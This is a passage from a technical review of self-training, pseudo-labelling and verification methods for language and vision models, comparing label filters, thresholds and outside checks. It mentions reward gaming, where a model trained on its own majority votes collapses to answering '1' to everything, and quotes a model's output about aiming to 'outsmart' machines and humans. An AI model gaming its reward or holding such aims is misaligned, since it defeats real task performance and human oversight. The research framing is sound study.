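In ordinary self-training, the labels stay fixed while the student learns from them, so a student that fits them becomes about as inaccurate as they are. With a live vote, the labels come from the model being trained and can change along with its answers, so its accuracy can fall far below that of its first labels.

Two experiments support this distinction. In one, from the SRT paper, the original model voted once on every problem, and training used those stored votes as labels. The labels were no more accurate than the first live votes, but training was stable and performance was comparable to SRT's. Always answering "1" now earned little reward, because the stored label was usually something else.

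Rahman and colleagues took 2,048 problems with true answers and replaced some of the answers with the model's own most common wrong answer in 96 attempts. Majority voting would produce the same labels when the majority is wrong, except that these labels stay fixed during training. Replacing 30% of the answers made little difference in most settings. Qwen models still improved on maths and science with 70% replaced, but Llama models on those subjects, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, got worse when 50% or more were replaced.

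However, general-purpose Qwen models collapsed with live votes on science. The comparison suggests that wrong labels alone would not have caused such a sudden failure. It is not exact, because the live-vote experiments used 1,024 problems and their share of wrong labels may have passed 70% during the collapse.

The two problems can also occur together. Even if a live vote never collapses to a single answer, it still strengthens wrong majorities on individual problems. Freezing the labels prevents the collapse but leaves those errors in place.

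### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the collapse. The SRT researchers held out 1% of the DAPO dataset, with true answers, and tracked the model's accuracy on it. Accuracy on this small set peaked at about the same training step as on the other test sets, so stopping there kept nearly all the gain. Stopping early requires some problems with true answers that are hard enough to show the decline, and it gives up any further improvement.

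Some warning signs of collapse can be detected without knowing the true answers. When SRT's model collapsed, its reward jumped, and so did the penalty for moving away from the original model. This penalty was part of the training from the start, but it did not prevent the collapse. Some of the damage may already be done by the time such a jump is obvious.

### A slower teacher and related questions

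Stored labels act as a teacher that never updates. They can't improve as the model does, so any systematic error in the first vote becomes a permanent target. *Co-rewarding* instead takes its labels from a slowly changing copy of the model, whose weights move only a little towards those of the model being trained (the student) at each step. The student then can't change its own labels quickly, but the labels can still improve over time. However, if the student drifts in a bad direction for long enough, the teacher will drift too.

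*Co-rewarding* also describes a version in which the model answers a problem and a reworded version of it, and the vote on each provides the label for the other. This helps with mistakes that depend on the wording, since the model may misread one version but not the other. It doesn't correct a misconception that affects both answers. The collapse also remains possible in principle, because if the model being trained casts both votes, it can still earn the full reward by answering "1" to everything. The reworded question must also have the same answer as the original.

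### Easier problems

The SRT researchers also trained on only the easiest third of DAPO. They chose these problems either by how often the original model solved them, which requires true answers, or by the share of its answers that matched its most common answer, which does not. Neither version collapsed in three passes through the data, and both performed comparably to a model trained with true answers on all of DAPO. The result also held for the 14-billion-weight model.

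The average reward on the easy set quickly settled at around 0.9, so the model had little more to gain by exploiting the set, but also little more to learn from it. The researchers note that a collapse could still happen with more training. Like a confidence threshold, choosing problems by the size of the majority lets confident errors through.

### Keeping minority answers alive

Other remedies try to keep the correct answer from disappearing from the sample. Yang and colleagues make smaller updates on problems where the model gives very few distinct answers. They also give confident answers more weight in the vote, using confidence scores collected throughout training. Their models train on the test problems without seeing the answers. The scores below are averages over three maths benchmarks.

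| Model | Before training | Majority vote | Yang and colleagues' method | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.2 | 51.6 | 53.8 | 78.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30.0 | 54.5 | 58.8 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 22.2 | 43.6 | 44.1 | 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.7 | 32.2 | 33.3 | 44.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.3 | 62.1 | 63.7 | 63.2 |

The share of agreeing answers rose more slowly with their method and settled at a lower level. Accuracy gains were modest, from 0.5 to 4.3 points, and the reduced updates accounted for less than a point of the gain on every model. The last column is more an upper limit than a fair comparison, because a model trained on the test problems with their true answers can partly memorise them.

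*RESTRAIN* credits every answer in proportion to how common it is, and penalises answers when the model is overconfident or agreement is very low. Wu, Tan and colleagues observe in *Beyond Majority Voting* that the correct answer to a complex problem is often in the minority, so their method has the model reflect on the candidate answers instead of counting them.

All these methods need the correct answer to be somewhere in the sample. If the model gives it 5% of the time, a sample of 32 will miss it about one time in five. At 1%, the sample will miss it almost three times in four. When the correct answer is missing, no way of weighting or rereading the candidates can recover it. A falling number of distinct answers is a useful warning that correct answers are vanishing, but the number also falls when the model settles on the correct answer. Telling the two cases apart requires true answers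 for at least some problems, or some other way to check.

### Training the model to check itself

*CoVerRL* (2026) calls the loss of variety and the less accurate rewards that result the "consensus trap." To address this, it trains the same model both to answer and to verify answers, with each skill providing training signals for the other. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) uses the size of the majority to decide when the model should verify answers. The model then checks each leading candidate several times before one becomes the label.

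As with RemoteZero's self-verification, this helps only if the model judges answers better than it produces them, and the same misconception can affect both.

### A better starting model

The model's ability before training seems to matter as much as the design of the reward. In the tests by Rahman and colleagues, only the maths-specialised Qwen models improved with majority voting. A Llama model with 3 billion weights got worse even as its reward rose.

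They then tried to repair the Llama model before reinforcement learning by training its base version on about 52 billion tokens of maths text, then on worked solutions to 43,500 problems with the full reasoning included. After this, majority voting improved its scores on maths and on a science test. The maths text did not help when the solutions left out the reasoning, but the full solutions helped a little even without the maths text. The remedy therefore depends on a large supply of outside text and on solutions with final answers known to be correct.

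## Can a model filter out its own errors?

A filter without ground truth has to rely on signs of uncertainty in the model's output. It can remove a wrong label only if the model assigned it lower confidence than its correct labels.

### Signs of doubt

The simplest sign of whether a label is correct is the probability the model gives it. A classifier gives each class a probability, and the highest one serves as its confidence. When a language model writes a longer answer, the equivalent is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which Gu and colleagues call entropy.

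A language model can also be prompted to give its confidence as a number between 0 and 1 after its answer, which takes only a few extra tokens.

Measuring agreement among samples, the share of the model's answers that match the most common one, takes more computation because the model has to answer each question several times. Agreement can instead be measured across separately trained models. Lee and colleagues, for example, kept a product only if four of five networks gave it.

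To check its own translation, a model can also translate an English sentence into Bemba and then back into English. A program compares the two English sentences and treats a close match as a sign that the Bemba is accurate.

Repeated sampling, comparison between models, and back-translation can all miss a systematic error. If a model labels every vanished top-up as a failed one, ten samples will agree on the wrong intent. Separately trained models may also agree on it if they learned from the same data. A model that has learned the wrong Bemba word for "lost" may also translate that word back as "lost", so the back-translation matches the original despite the error.

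Wan, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Self-Adaptive Prompting*, measure agreement by how spread out the answers are. If a model answers a question *m* times, and *p* is the share of samples that give a particular answer, the score is

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log m}\sum p\log p$$

with one term in the sum for each distinct answer. It is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they all differ. Seven answers split 5–2 score 0.31, and a 5–1–1 split scores 0.41, although the majority is the same size in both. On three sets of maths word problems, the questions that Google's PaLM-62B answered correctly had significantly lower scores than those it got wrong.

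### What a filter does to label accuracy

For example, if a teacher model gets 70 of 100 labels right, a filter that passes 90% of the right labels and 30% of the wrong ones keeps 63 right labels and 9 wrong ones. The accuracy of the kept labels is 63 out of 72, or 87.5%, up from 70% before filtering.

Suppose training on these labels makes the model more confident in its errors, so that 70% of the wrong labels pass in the next round. The filter now keeps 63 right labels and 21 wrong ones, and the accuracy of the kept labels drops to 75%. The number of kept labels rises from 72 to 84, so anyone who tracked only that count would think the model had improved.

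The general rule is

$$\frac{a'}{1-a'}=\frac{a}{1-a}\cdot\frac{s}{f}$$

where *a* and *a*′ are the label accuracy before and after filtering, *s* is the share of right labels that pass, and *f* is the share of wrong labels that pass. The filter multiplies the odds that a label is right by *s*/*f*, which is 3 in the first round of the example and about 1.3 in the second. A poor teacher stays fairly poor even with a good filter. With the 36% accuracy that GPT-4o-mini had on graduate-level science questions, the first filter would give labels that are 63% right.

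*MILES* reports enough figures to estimate real pass rates. Its system, running on GPT-4.1-mini, counts the model as confident on a problem when its sampled answers agree. The last two columns below are calculated from the others and are rough, because the accuracy on all problems is an average over several runs.

| Benchmark | Accuracy on all problems | Confident problems | Accuracy on those | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass |
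|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.2% | 442 of 500 | 96.8% | 96% | 26% |
| AIME 2024 | 59.7% | 18 of 30 | 94.4% | 95% | 8% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.7% | 17 of 30 | 76.5% | 81% | 29% |
| GPQA | 72.0% | 159 of 198 | 79.9% | 89% | 58% |
| MMLU-Pro, physics | 83.0% | 181 of 200 | 88.4% | 96% | 62% |
| MMLU-Pro, engineering | 72.3% | 165 of 200 | 83.0% | 95% | 51% |

On the maths benchmarks, the filter did at least about as well as in the first round of the invented example. On the science and engineering questions, it let through more than half of the wrong answers, which is closer to the result in the second round. The model had not trained on its own labels here, so it was confident in these errors from the start.

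### A fixed threshold

In FixMatch, the network labels a slightly shifted or flipped copy of an image. If its top probability is at least 0.95, it then trains to give the same label to a heavily distorted copy. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, measured what different thresholds let through on CIFAR-10 with 250 true labels:

| Threshold | Labels kept at the end of training | Wrong labels among those kept | Test error |
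|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.8% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| 0.9 | 99.2% | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| 0.95 | 98.1% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.97 | 96.4% | 2.3% | 5.0% |
| 0.99 | 92.1% | 2.1% | 5.1% |

Raising the threshold steadily improved label accuracy, but above 0.95 the test error stopped falling, perhaps because there were fewer labels. However, test error differed by at most 0.2 points between thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99, while the method's error varied by about 0.3 points depending on which images had true labels. These results suggest that a very low threshold does harm and that the exact choice among high ones matters little on this dataset.

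With a threshold of 0.95, the filter discards most images early in training, when few predictions are confident enough to pass. It lets in more as the network grows more confident, and by the end it discards hardly any. Sohn and colleagues describe this as a curriculum that arises without extra effort.

The last row shows the limit of this approach. If the probabilities were accurate, labels with a probability of at least 0.99 would be wrong at most 1% of the time, but they were wrong 2.1% of the time. Nearly 2% of the whole pool therefore had a wrong label that the network rated as almost certain. Amini and colleagues also warn against very high thresholds, because these rely heavily on a confidence measure that may be biased when the seed set is small. The best threshold may also change from round to round.

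A threshold alone does not keep the loop stable, either. When Sohn and colleagues kept the threshold but trained the network on slightly altered images instead of heavily distorted ones, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, about the level of guessing among ten classes.

### A threshold for each class

A single threshold favours the classes that the network learns first. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FlexMatch*, replaced it with one per class. They count how many unlabelled images the network assigns to a class with a probability above 0.95, and divide by the count for the class with the most. With β as that ratio, the threshold for the class is

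$$T=0.95\cdot\frac{\beta}{2-\beta}$$

If the leading class has 1,000 confident images and another has 500, β is 0.5 for the second class and its threshold drops to 0.32. As the network improves on that class, more of its images pass 0.95 confidence and its threshold rises.

| Test error | FixMatch | FlexMatch |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40 true labels | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 400 true labels | 46.4% | 39.9% |
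| STL-10, 40 true labels | 36.0% | 29.2% |
| SVHN, 40 true labels | 3.8% | 8.2% |
| SVHN, 1,000 true labels | 2.0% | 6.7% |

FlexMatch also learned faster than FixMatch. After 200,000 training steps on CIFAR-10, FlexMatch had reached 94% accuracy, while FixMatch was at 56% because it had not properly learned half of the classes.

The exception is SVHN, a set of house-number photographs in which some digits are much more common than others. A class can have a low count because it is rare or because it is difficult, and the method treats both cases the same way. If one digit is a third as common as the most common digit, its β cannot go above about a third even when the network recognises every example. Its threshold then stays at or below 0.19, which nearly any guess passes when there are ten classes. Zhang and colleagues think this is why wrong labels kept entering the training data. *A Review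 of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) lists equal class sizes among the method's assumptions, and real pools often violate it. Some of the bank's 77 intents must be far rarer than others.

### Filtering the examples in a prompt

For prompts, Gu and colleagues compared filtered and unfiltered pseudo-demonstrations on their 16 datasets with two models, for a total of 32 settings. Without a filter, the self-labelled prompts scored below the baseline of 16 true examples in 20 of the 32. (On reasoning tasks, the baseline used whichever number of examples up to 16 worked best.) With the filter, the self-labelled prompts beat the baseline on every task except sorting CLINC queries into domains, where the two tied. Each filtered score comes from whichever of several prompt sizes did best on the test questions, which inflates the results, but the difference is large enough that the filter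 clearly matters.

Their reasoning tasks also compare the model's own filter with a perfect one, Reinforced ICL, which keeps only the model's worked solutions whose final answer is correct. With GPT-4o-mini, Reinforced ICL scored 54.5% on graduate-level science questions, against 42.4% for the model's own filter. On the other four tasks, its advantage was 10 points for questions about dates, 3 for logic puzzles, 1.9 for maths and zero for geometric shapes. The gap was widest on the science questions, where one would expect a filter to let through the most errors. The result for dates is doubtful, because another comparison in the same work puts the self-filtered method at 42% or lower on that task instead of 79%.

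Gu and colleagues also compared the signs of doubt with each other, and the table gives the average scores. The translation scores measure overlap with a reference translation, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

| Task and model | Stated confidence | Agreement among ten samples | Token probability | Translating back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, GPT-4o-mini | 79.5 | 81.3 | | |
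| Classification, GPT-4o | 83.9 | 84.2 | | |
| Translation, GPT-4o-mini | 35.6 | | 34.8 | 35.1 |
| Translation, GPT-4o | 39.7 | | 38.6 | 39.1 |
| Reasoning, GPT-4o-mini | 56.6 | 52.0 | 55.2 | |
| Reasoning, GPT-4o | 63.2 | 63.9 | 63.9 | |

Agreement beat stated confidence on four of the five classification datasets with each model, but with GPT-4o the average difference was only 0.3 points, and agreement needs ten answers per input. Agreement doesn't work for translation, because two good translations rarely match word for word. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number worked best for all six languages with both models, ahead of the more elaborate round trip. On reasoning tasks, the ranking changed with the model. The test sets had only 99 to 200 questions, so most of these gaps are too small to settle which measure is best.

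### IterPSD, step by step

Gu and colleagues attributed the fall in their scaling curves to accumulated errors, and designed an algorithm called IterPSD to reduce them. IterPSD labels the pool in chunks and adds confident labels from earlier chunks to the prompt for later ones.

The algorithm starts with the true examples, the unlabelled pool and two empty lists, one for all the labels it produces and one for only the confident ones. It repeats the following steps until the pool is empty.

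1. If the confident list has grown beyond a maximum size κ, replace it with the κ most confident labels produced so far.
2. Choose *K* inputs from the pool.
3. Label them with a prompt that contains the true examples and the confident list, and score the model's confidence in each label.
4. Add the labels that reach the confidence threshold to the confident list.
5. Add all *K* labels to the full list, and remove their inputs from the pool.

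The output is the full list, and the filter selects examples from it for the final prompt. The cap in step 1 limits the length of the labelling prompt. It also means that a label that missed the threshold can return, since the replacements come from the full list.

Step 2 fills a share ε of the chunk with a varied selection of inputs and the rest with the inputs most similar to examples the algorithm has already labelled, which should be easier to label. (The printed pseudocode picks the least similar inputs, but the description makes clear that the most similar are intended.) Gu and colleagues found that at least half of each chunk should be varied. When they chose inputs by similarity alone, the examples became uniform and biased the model's predictions, which they compare to confirmation bias.

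They tried chunks of 100, 500 and 1,000 inputs, varied shares of 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and caps of 300, 500 and 1,000. Chunks of 500, a varied share of 0.8 and a cap of 1,000 worked best on every classification task except financial sentiment. For the bank's pool of up to 5,000 messages, that means up to ten chunks, each with 400 varied messages and 100 similar ones. The prompt for the first chunk contains no self-labelled examples. If a tenth of the labels pass each time, the prompt contains 50 for the second chunk and 450 for the tenth, so the cap would matter only if tied scores let more through.

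With GPT-4o-mini, taking the better of two confidence measures for each method, the results were:

| Task | One pass | IterPSD | Relative gain | Extra correct answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank messages | 75.7% | 78.0% | 3.1% | about 5 |
| CLINC, intents | 73.5% | 78.5% | 6.8% | 10 |
| CLINC, domains | 91.5% | 94.5% | 3.3% | 6 |
| FewEvent | 69.0% | 73.5% | 6.5% | 9 |
| Financial sentiment | 98.0% | 98.5% | 0.5% | 1 |

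(Gu and colleagues' tables disagree about which CLINC task is the easier one, so those two rows may be the wrong way round.)

All five differences favour IterPSD, but even the largest, 5 points on 200 questions, could be due to chance. They also depend on the confidence measure. With stated confidence, IterPSD gained 7 points on FewEvent and nothing on CLINC intents. With agreement among samples as the measure, it gained 1 point on FewEvent and 5 on CLINC intents. Gu and colleagues do not mention a separate set of questions for choosing the settings, so some of the gain may come from tuning them on the test questions.

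The method brought no consistent gain on translation. Gu and colleagues say each chunk has to add at least 100 examples to avoid sampling noise, and performance tends to drop after about 200, so the loop stops after two or three passes.

### Curriculum labelling

IterPSD builds on an older idea that Cascante-Bonilla, Tan and colleagues applied to images in *Curriculum Labeling* (2021). Their method selects labels by confidence percentile instead of a fixed threshold. The network trains on the most confident 20% of its labels, labels the pool again, takes the most confident 40%, and continues in steps of 20 points until it uses the whole pool. It restarts from fresh weights before each round. The method reached 94.9% on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 true labels and 68.9% on ImageNet with 10% of the images labeled. FixMatch did slightly better on both, at about 95.7% and 71.5%. *Revisiting Self-Training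 with Regularized Pseudo-Labeling for Tabular Data* (2023) found the percentile approach useful for tabular data too, where fixed thresholds had been standard.

Curriculum labelling postpones doubtful labels instead of removing them, since its last round uses every label, including those in which the network has least confidence. This works if the network labels those inputs better by the last round. IterPSD labels each input only once, so no later step corrects an early label that is wrong and confident, and it can stay in the prompt for the rest of the run. The easy-to-hard order is also much weaker in IterPSD, since four-fifths of each chunk are not chosen for similarity. Gu and colleagues tested chunks with no similar inputs but do not report how much worse they were, so the benefit of the ordering is unknown.

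*Pseudo-Labeled Auto-Curriculum Learning for Semi-Supervised Keypoint Localization* compares schedules for selecting pseudo-labels when training a network to find body joints in sports photographs, with true labels for 5% of the images. A network trained on those labels alone scored 40.2, and plain pseudo-labelling lowered the score to 37.4. Curriculum labelling raised it to 61.3, and a schedule of thresholds learned by trial and error reached 70.8. The first two scores come from another group's experiments, so the size of the gain over them is uncertain. The learned schedule's advantage over curriculum labelling also depends partly on ground truth, because the system tested 128 candidate schedules in each round on a labelled validation set.

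### Does feeding labels back reduce error or hide it?

If the labels fed back into training are mostly right, they should help the model label the next chunk. If they contain a systematic error, the model will probably repeat it with more confidence, and the filter will then let more of the wrong labels through, as in the second half of the invented example.

IterPSD's test scores are measured against true labels, so if the gains on the classification tasks are real, the loop cannot only have been hiding errors. But better scores need not mean more accurate pseudo-labels, because IterPSD also changes which inputs reach the prompt. Gu and colleagues did not report the label accuracy of each chunk, which would have settled the question. On four of the five tasks, IterPSD's performance peaked at 500 to 1,000 examples, while the one-pass method peaked at 1,000 or 2,000. If the loop had removed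 most of the accumulated error, its peak should have come later, so there is some reason to doubt that it did.

There is more direct evidence that the kind of wrong examples a confidence filter misses are the most harmful. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) studies models that choose from a list of options, with similar labelled examples in the prompt. In its tests, the examples no longer clearly beat an empty prompt when 30% of their labels were wrong and named classes close to the true one. The gain was 0.7 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 2.9. When all the labels in a prompt were wrong, accuracy was about 13 points lower if they named the same wrong class than if they named different ones. A teacher's confident mistakes, like the mislabelled top-ups, are likely to be both plausible and consistent.

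Confidence can also rise along with the error. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes language-model agents that use a memory of earlier problems to solve new ones. In one case, the memory had linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling a total. The agent worked out the correct answer, 61, then doubled it and answered 122. In some cases, the agent was more confident in the wrong answers its memory had induced than in its correct ones. These are individual case studies, so they don't show how often this happens.

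A practical check is to mix some inputs with known answers into each chunk and track the pass rates for right and wrong labels separately. In the invented example, the pass rate for wrong labels rises from 30% to 70%, and this check would show the rise long before the number of confident labels looked suspicious. The check matters most when the filter relies on agreement among samples, because training on majority votes directly raises that agreement.

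### What the filter throws away

Filtering also removes correct labels, mostly on difficult inputs. Suppose the 70% accuracy in the invented example is an average over a pool of 1,000 labels, half on easy inputs, where 95% are right, and half on hard inputs, where 45% are right. With the same pass rates as before, the filter keeps 435 easy labels, 98% of them right, and 285 hard ones, 71% of them right. The average is still 87.5%, but the share of hard inputs has dropped from 50% to 40%, and nearly all the remaining errors are on them. Real filters probably pass fewer of the correct labels on hard inputs, since the model is less sure of those, so more hard inputs would be lost.

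This reduces coverage. If the filter removes every example of a rare intent, the student has nothing to learn it from. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* reports that deleting the last correct example from a prompt lowered performance by 10.1 points more than deleting the second, even when no wrong labels took their place. Removing the only example of a rare intent may therefore do a lot of harm, while removing one of 50 examples of a common intent probably does almost none.

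Examples that survive can also be too alike. Wan and colleagues asked PaLM-62B to work out how much money a boy had left. When the prompt contained a correct worked example that repeated the same sentences several times, the model repeated itself and never reached an answer. When it contained a wrong example that kept halving its result, the model halved its own answer down to zero. The model got the right answer when that wrong example was paired with a correct, concise one. Their selection score therefore combines the measure of disagreement with a penalty for repetition. On six arithmetic and logic tasks with PaLM-62B and GPT-3, selecting examples this way raised average accuracy by 10 to 15% over majority voting without examples. For the much larger PaLM-540B, the gain was just over 3%.

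In the *MILES* experiment that removed confident errors, the system learned only from the 13 of 17 confident problems that had the right answer, and its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 60.33% to 60.00%. The paper attributes the drop to reduced coverage, but the difference is a tenth of one problem on average and could easily be chance.

Raters who did not know which answers were correct also scored individual reasoning steps from the high-confidence problems on a scale from 0 to 2. Steps guided by the memory averaged 1.85 for correctness when the final answer was right and 1.40 when it was wrong.

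Collecting more material made a much bigger difference than cleaning it. When the system increased its trial solutions per confident problem from 20 to 40, the memory grew from 10 stored instructions to 25, and accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 51.3% to 60.3%. Some of that gain may have come from the additional trials also training the system to choose which instruction to apply.

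## How much outside checking is needed?

A filter that relies on the model's own confidence gets worse as training makes the model more confident in its mistakes. A check from outside the model avoids this. For example, when a customer writes about a vanished top-up, a program can check the bank's ledger to see whether the money arrived and then left again. If it did, the program can reject the label "failed top-up", however confident the model is.

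An outside check can make errors too, and their pattern matters more than their number. Suppose a model gets 70% of its labels right, a check passes every right label and 30% of the wrong ones, and each new model is as accurate as the labels it learned from. If the check lets wrong labels through at random, accuracy rises to 88.6% after one round, 96.3% after two and 98.9% after three. If the check always misses the same kind of mistake, the wrong labels that pass in the first round pass in every later round, and accuracy stays at 88.6%.

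*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) proves a similar result for repeated retraining on verified data. In the long run the model converges to the verifier's "knowledge center", so the improvement lasts only if the verifier has no bias. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model converges but not what it converges to. The early gains can still be large. An image generator first trained on 500 pictures of handwritten digits, then retrained on its own filtered output for 40 rounds, drew digits that looked about as good as those of a model trained on the full dataset.

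### Four kinds of check

The table ranks the common checks from most to least independent of the model.

| Check | Where its information comes from | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Running code, or a proof checker | Fixed rules of a formal language | Tests that are too easy, or a problem stated wrongly |
| Known final answers | Whoever wrote the answer key | Wrong reasoning that reaches the right answer |
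| A separately trained verifier | The labels it learned from | Mistakes it has in common with the model |
| A few human-labelled examples | The people who labelled them | Any wrong pseudo-label on another input |

A proof checker verifies every step of a formal proof, so it catches bad reasoning that an answer key would miss. Suppose a model works out 30 of 100 four-option questions correctly and guesses on the other 70. It will guess about 17 or 18 of them right, so more than a third of the solutions that match the key contain no valid reasoning. This does no harm when the label is a bank customer's intent, because the student learns only the intent, but it can do harm when the student trains on the whole solution.

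### How little good data is enough in theory

In *Escaping Collapse* (NeurIPS 2025), Amin, Babakniya and colleagues asked how much outside information a self-training loop needs to keep improving. Their method borrows from boosting, which builds an accurate classifier from many weak ones. Boosting trains a weak classifier, gives more weight to the examples it got wrong, trains another, and repeats, then combines all the classifiers by a vote. Amin and colleagues instead assume a strong learner with weak data.

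1. The model answers every question in a pool *k* times.
2. A checker marks the answers right or wrong. If a question has a right answer, that answer goes into the training data.
3. The remaining questions go to an outside labeller, such as a person, who gets at least a share β of them right. Nobody checks these labels.
4. The unchecked labels join the training data with a fixed total weight α, so each one counts for more as the list of unsolved questions gets shorter.
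5. A new model trains on everything collected so far.

Suppose the pool has 1,000 questions, the first model gets them all wrong, and β is 10%. The labeller gets 100 right in the first round. The next model learns those answers along with 900 wrong ones, and the checker then identifies the 100 right ones. The other 900 questions go back to the labeller, which gets 90 right, and each later round solves 10% of the questions that remain. After 22 rounds, fewer than 100 questions are unsolved.

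Earlier wrong labels stay in the data but don't block progress. If the labeller first gets a question right in the tenth round, the data holds nine wrong labels for it and one right one. The right label has the most weight because it is the newest, and the next model gives that answer at least 15% of the time. With enough attempts, one will be right, the checker will find it, and every later round will add another right answer.

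The theorem says that the final model answers questions from the pool *P* correctly with probability at least 1 − ε if the number of rounds *T* and the number of attempts *k* satisfy

$$T\ge\frac{\ln(2/\varepsilon)}{\beta}+\frac{2\alpha}{\beta\varepsilon}+1,\qquad k\ge\frac{2\ln T+\ln|P|}{\beta}$$

The guarantee fails with probability at most 1/*T*. For 95% accuracy on 1,000 questions, with β at 10% and α at 0.05, the method needs 58 rounds and 151 attempts per question. Lowering β to 1% raises these to 570 and 1,960. Both α and β must be above zero, because a model that starts out wrong on every question can't find the right answers without an outside source.

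The theorem assumes a checker that never makes a mistake, so it doesn't show that 1% good data is enough by itself. Amin and colleagues point out that such a checker allows a simpler method, in which the labeller keeps retrying the unsolved questions and the checker keeps the correct answers. This would take about as many rounds, so most of the outside information comes from the checker.

Another weak point is that the labeller's success rate must stay above β even on the hardest questions left. Amin and colleagues expect people working alone to answer the easy questions first and then do much worse. They argue that an improving model prevents this, since correcting a nearly right answer is easier for a person than writing one from scratch. The theorem also covers only the questions in the pool and assumes that the student reproduces its training data exactly.

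### What the answer key contributed

Amin and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 2 billion weights, using school maths problems from GSM8K and short programming tasks from MBPP. The original Gemma model served as the outside labeller and produced a fixed number of answers per round. On GSM8K this was 56,000 answers, which meant eight for each of the 7,000 problems at first and more for each one as the list of unsolved problems shrank. The researchers used the answer key to sort both the labeller's answers and the model's own, so all the new information in the experiment came from the key.

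| Training | GSM8K test score | GSM8K training problems solved at least once in 8 attempts | MBPP test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 62.6% | 27.4% |
| Human-written solutions, one round | 36.9% | 74.4% | 25.8% |
| Own answers, unchecked, five rounds | 15.3% | 39.3% | 19.4% |
| Own correct answers only, five rounds | 37.1% | 72.8% | 32.0% |
| Boosting, five rounds | 44.6% | 84.3% | 32.8% |
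| Boosting, labeller given random problems | 42.0% | 78.3% | 33.4% |

Without a check, the model lost nearly a third of its score on both tasks. With the answer key as a filter, the same loop did as well on GSM8K as training on human-written solutions. Filtering alone can't supply an answer to a problem the model always gets wrong, which is probably why boosting did better. In another version, the GSM8K score was still 43.8% even when half of the labeller's data was wrong.

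Giving the labeller only the unsolved problems added 2.6 points on GSM8K and nothing on MBPP. MBPP had fewer than 400 training problems, and the methods that used the key all scored between 31.6% and 33.4% on its test set.

### Answers that a program works out

A program can also supply the correct answers. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single model writes its own programming exercises and solves them, starting from one trivial program. Each exercise consists of a program and an input, which the model writes, and an output, which Python produces by running the program.

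If the program adds up a list of numbers and the input is 2, 3 and 4, the output is 9. The model may have to predict the 9 from the program and the input. It may have to find an input that gives 9, and any list with that sum counts, including one containing only 9. Or it may see some inputs with their outputs and have to write the program, which Python then tests on other inputs.

R-Zero used the model's most common answer as the label, and that answer was often wrong. Zhao and colleagues instead run each program in Python and use its output as the label, which is correct as long as the program always returns the same result. They check this by running each program twice. A program that returns one result 90% of the time and another result otherwise would still pass 82% of the time, but such programs are probably rare.

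Training raised the average score of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model specialised in programming from 40.2 to 50.4 on a mix of programming and maths benchmarks. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 curated maths problems, scored 48.6. The gain was largest in maths, from 23.9 to 39.1, although this training used only code. Three of the four comparison models trained on curated maths problems still did better in maths, scoring from 41.6 to 45.8. The average gain grew with model size, from 5.7 points for the 3-billion-weight version to about 13 for the 14-billion-weight version.

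Python checks only the final answer to each exercise. While solving one, a Llama model trained this way wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues conclude that such a loop still needs human oversight. The check also works only for tasks whose answers a program can verify, and they suggest formal mathematics and simulated worlds as other possible sources of checks.

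### What perfect filtering would add

For tasks where a program can't produce the answer, comparing Gu and colleagues' confidence filter with Reinforced ICL, which filters by true answers, shows how much a perfect filter could add. Filtering by true answers gave 12 more correct answers out of 99 in graduate-level science, but only about three more out of 150 in maths. With the confidence filter, the model got fewer than half the questions right in both subjects, so a low starting score did not guarantee a large gain.

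Reinforced ICL, which Gu and colleagues treat as an upper bound, is an upper bound only on what filtering can achieve. It can keep a solution with faulty reasoning, and it has no solution to keep for a question that the model never answers correctly. A person could add more by supplying solutions to those questions.

### A verifier trained on 200 answers

With known answers to a few problems, researchers can also train a verifier to check many more. In *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*, Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026) had a small Qwen model (half a billion weights) attempt 200 maths problems with known answers. They marked each solution correct or incorrect and trained a copy of the model to predict the mark. The original model then attempted 100,000 problems without known answers, and the verifier accepted 34,731 of its solutions. Kato and colleagues trained the model on the 2,911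 solutions the verifier was most certain about and the 200 problems with known answers.

| Training data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 25.2% |
| 200 true labels | 26.6% |
| 200 true labels and all 100,000 of the model's own solutions | 25.6% |
| 200 true labels and the 34,731 accepted solutions | 27.4% |
| 200 true labels and the 2,911 most certain ones | 30.1% |
| 3,000 true labels | 30.6% |

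The verifier was not very good by itself. The model solves about a quarter of such problems, so at most about 25,000 of its 100,000 solutions could have been right, and more than a quarter of the accepted ones must have been wrong. The strict selection improved accuracy and increased the benefit of more data. Going from 10,000 unlabelled problems to 100,000 raised accuracy from 28.2% to 30.1% with the strict selection, but only from 27.2% to 27.4% without it.

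Kato and colleagues say the method matches 10 to 15 times as many labels. This overstates the saving, because they used another 500 labelled problems to decide when to stop training and how strict the selection should be. If those are counted for both methods, the comparison is 700 labels against 3,500, a factor of five. The test had 500 problems, so each score has a standard error of about two points.

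A second experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that answers questions about pictures by writing short programs. It scored 54.1% with the verifier, 51.8% with 200 labels alone, and 54.5% with 2,000 labels.

The verifier and the model start from the same weights, so they probably miss some of the same errors. Only the 200 marks are independent. They depend only on the final answer, so the verifier learns to approve faulty solutions that end correctly.

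### A few human examples in the loop

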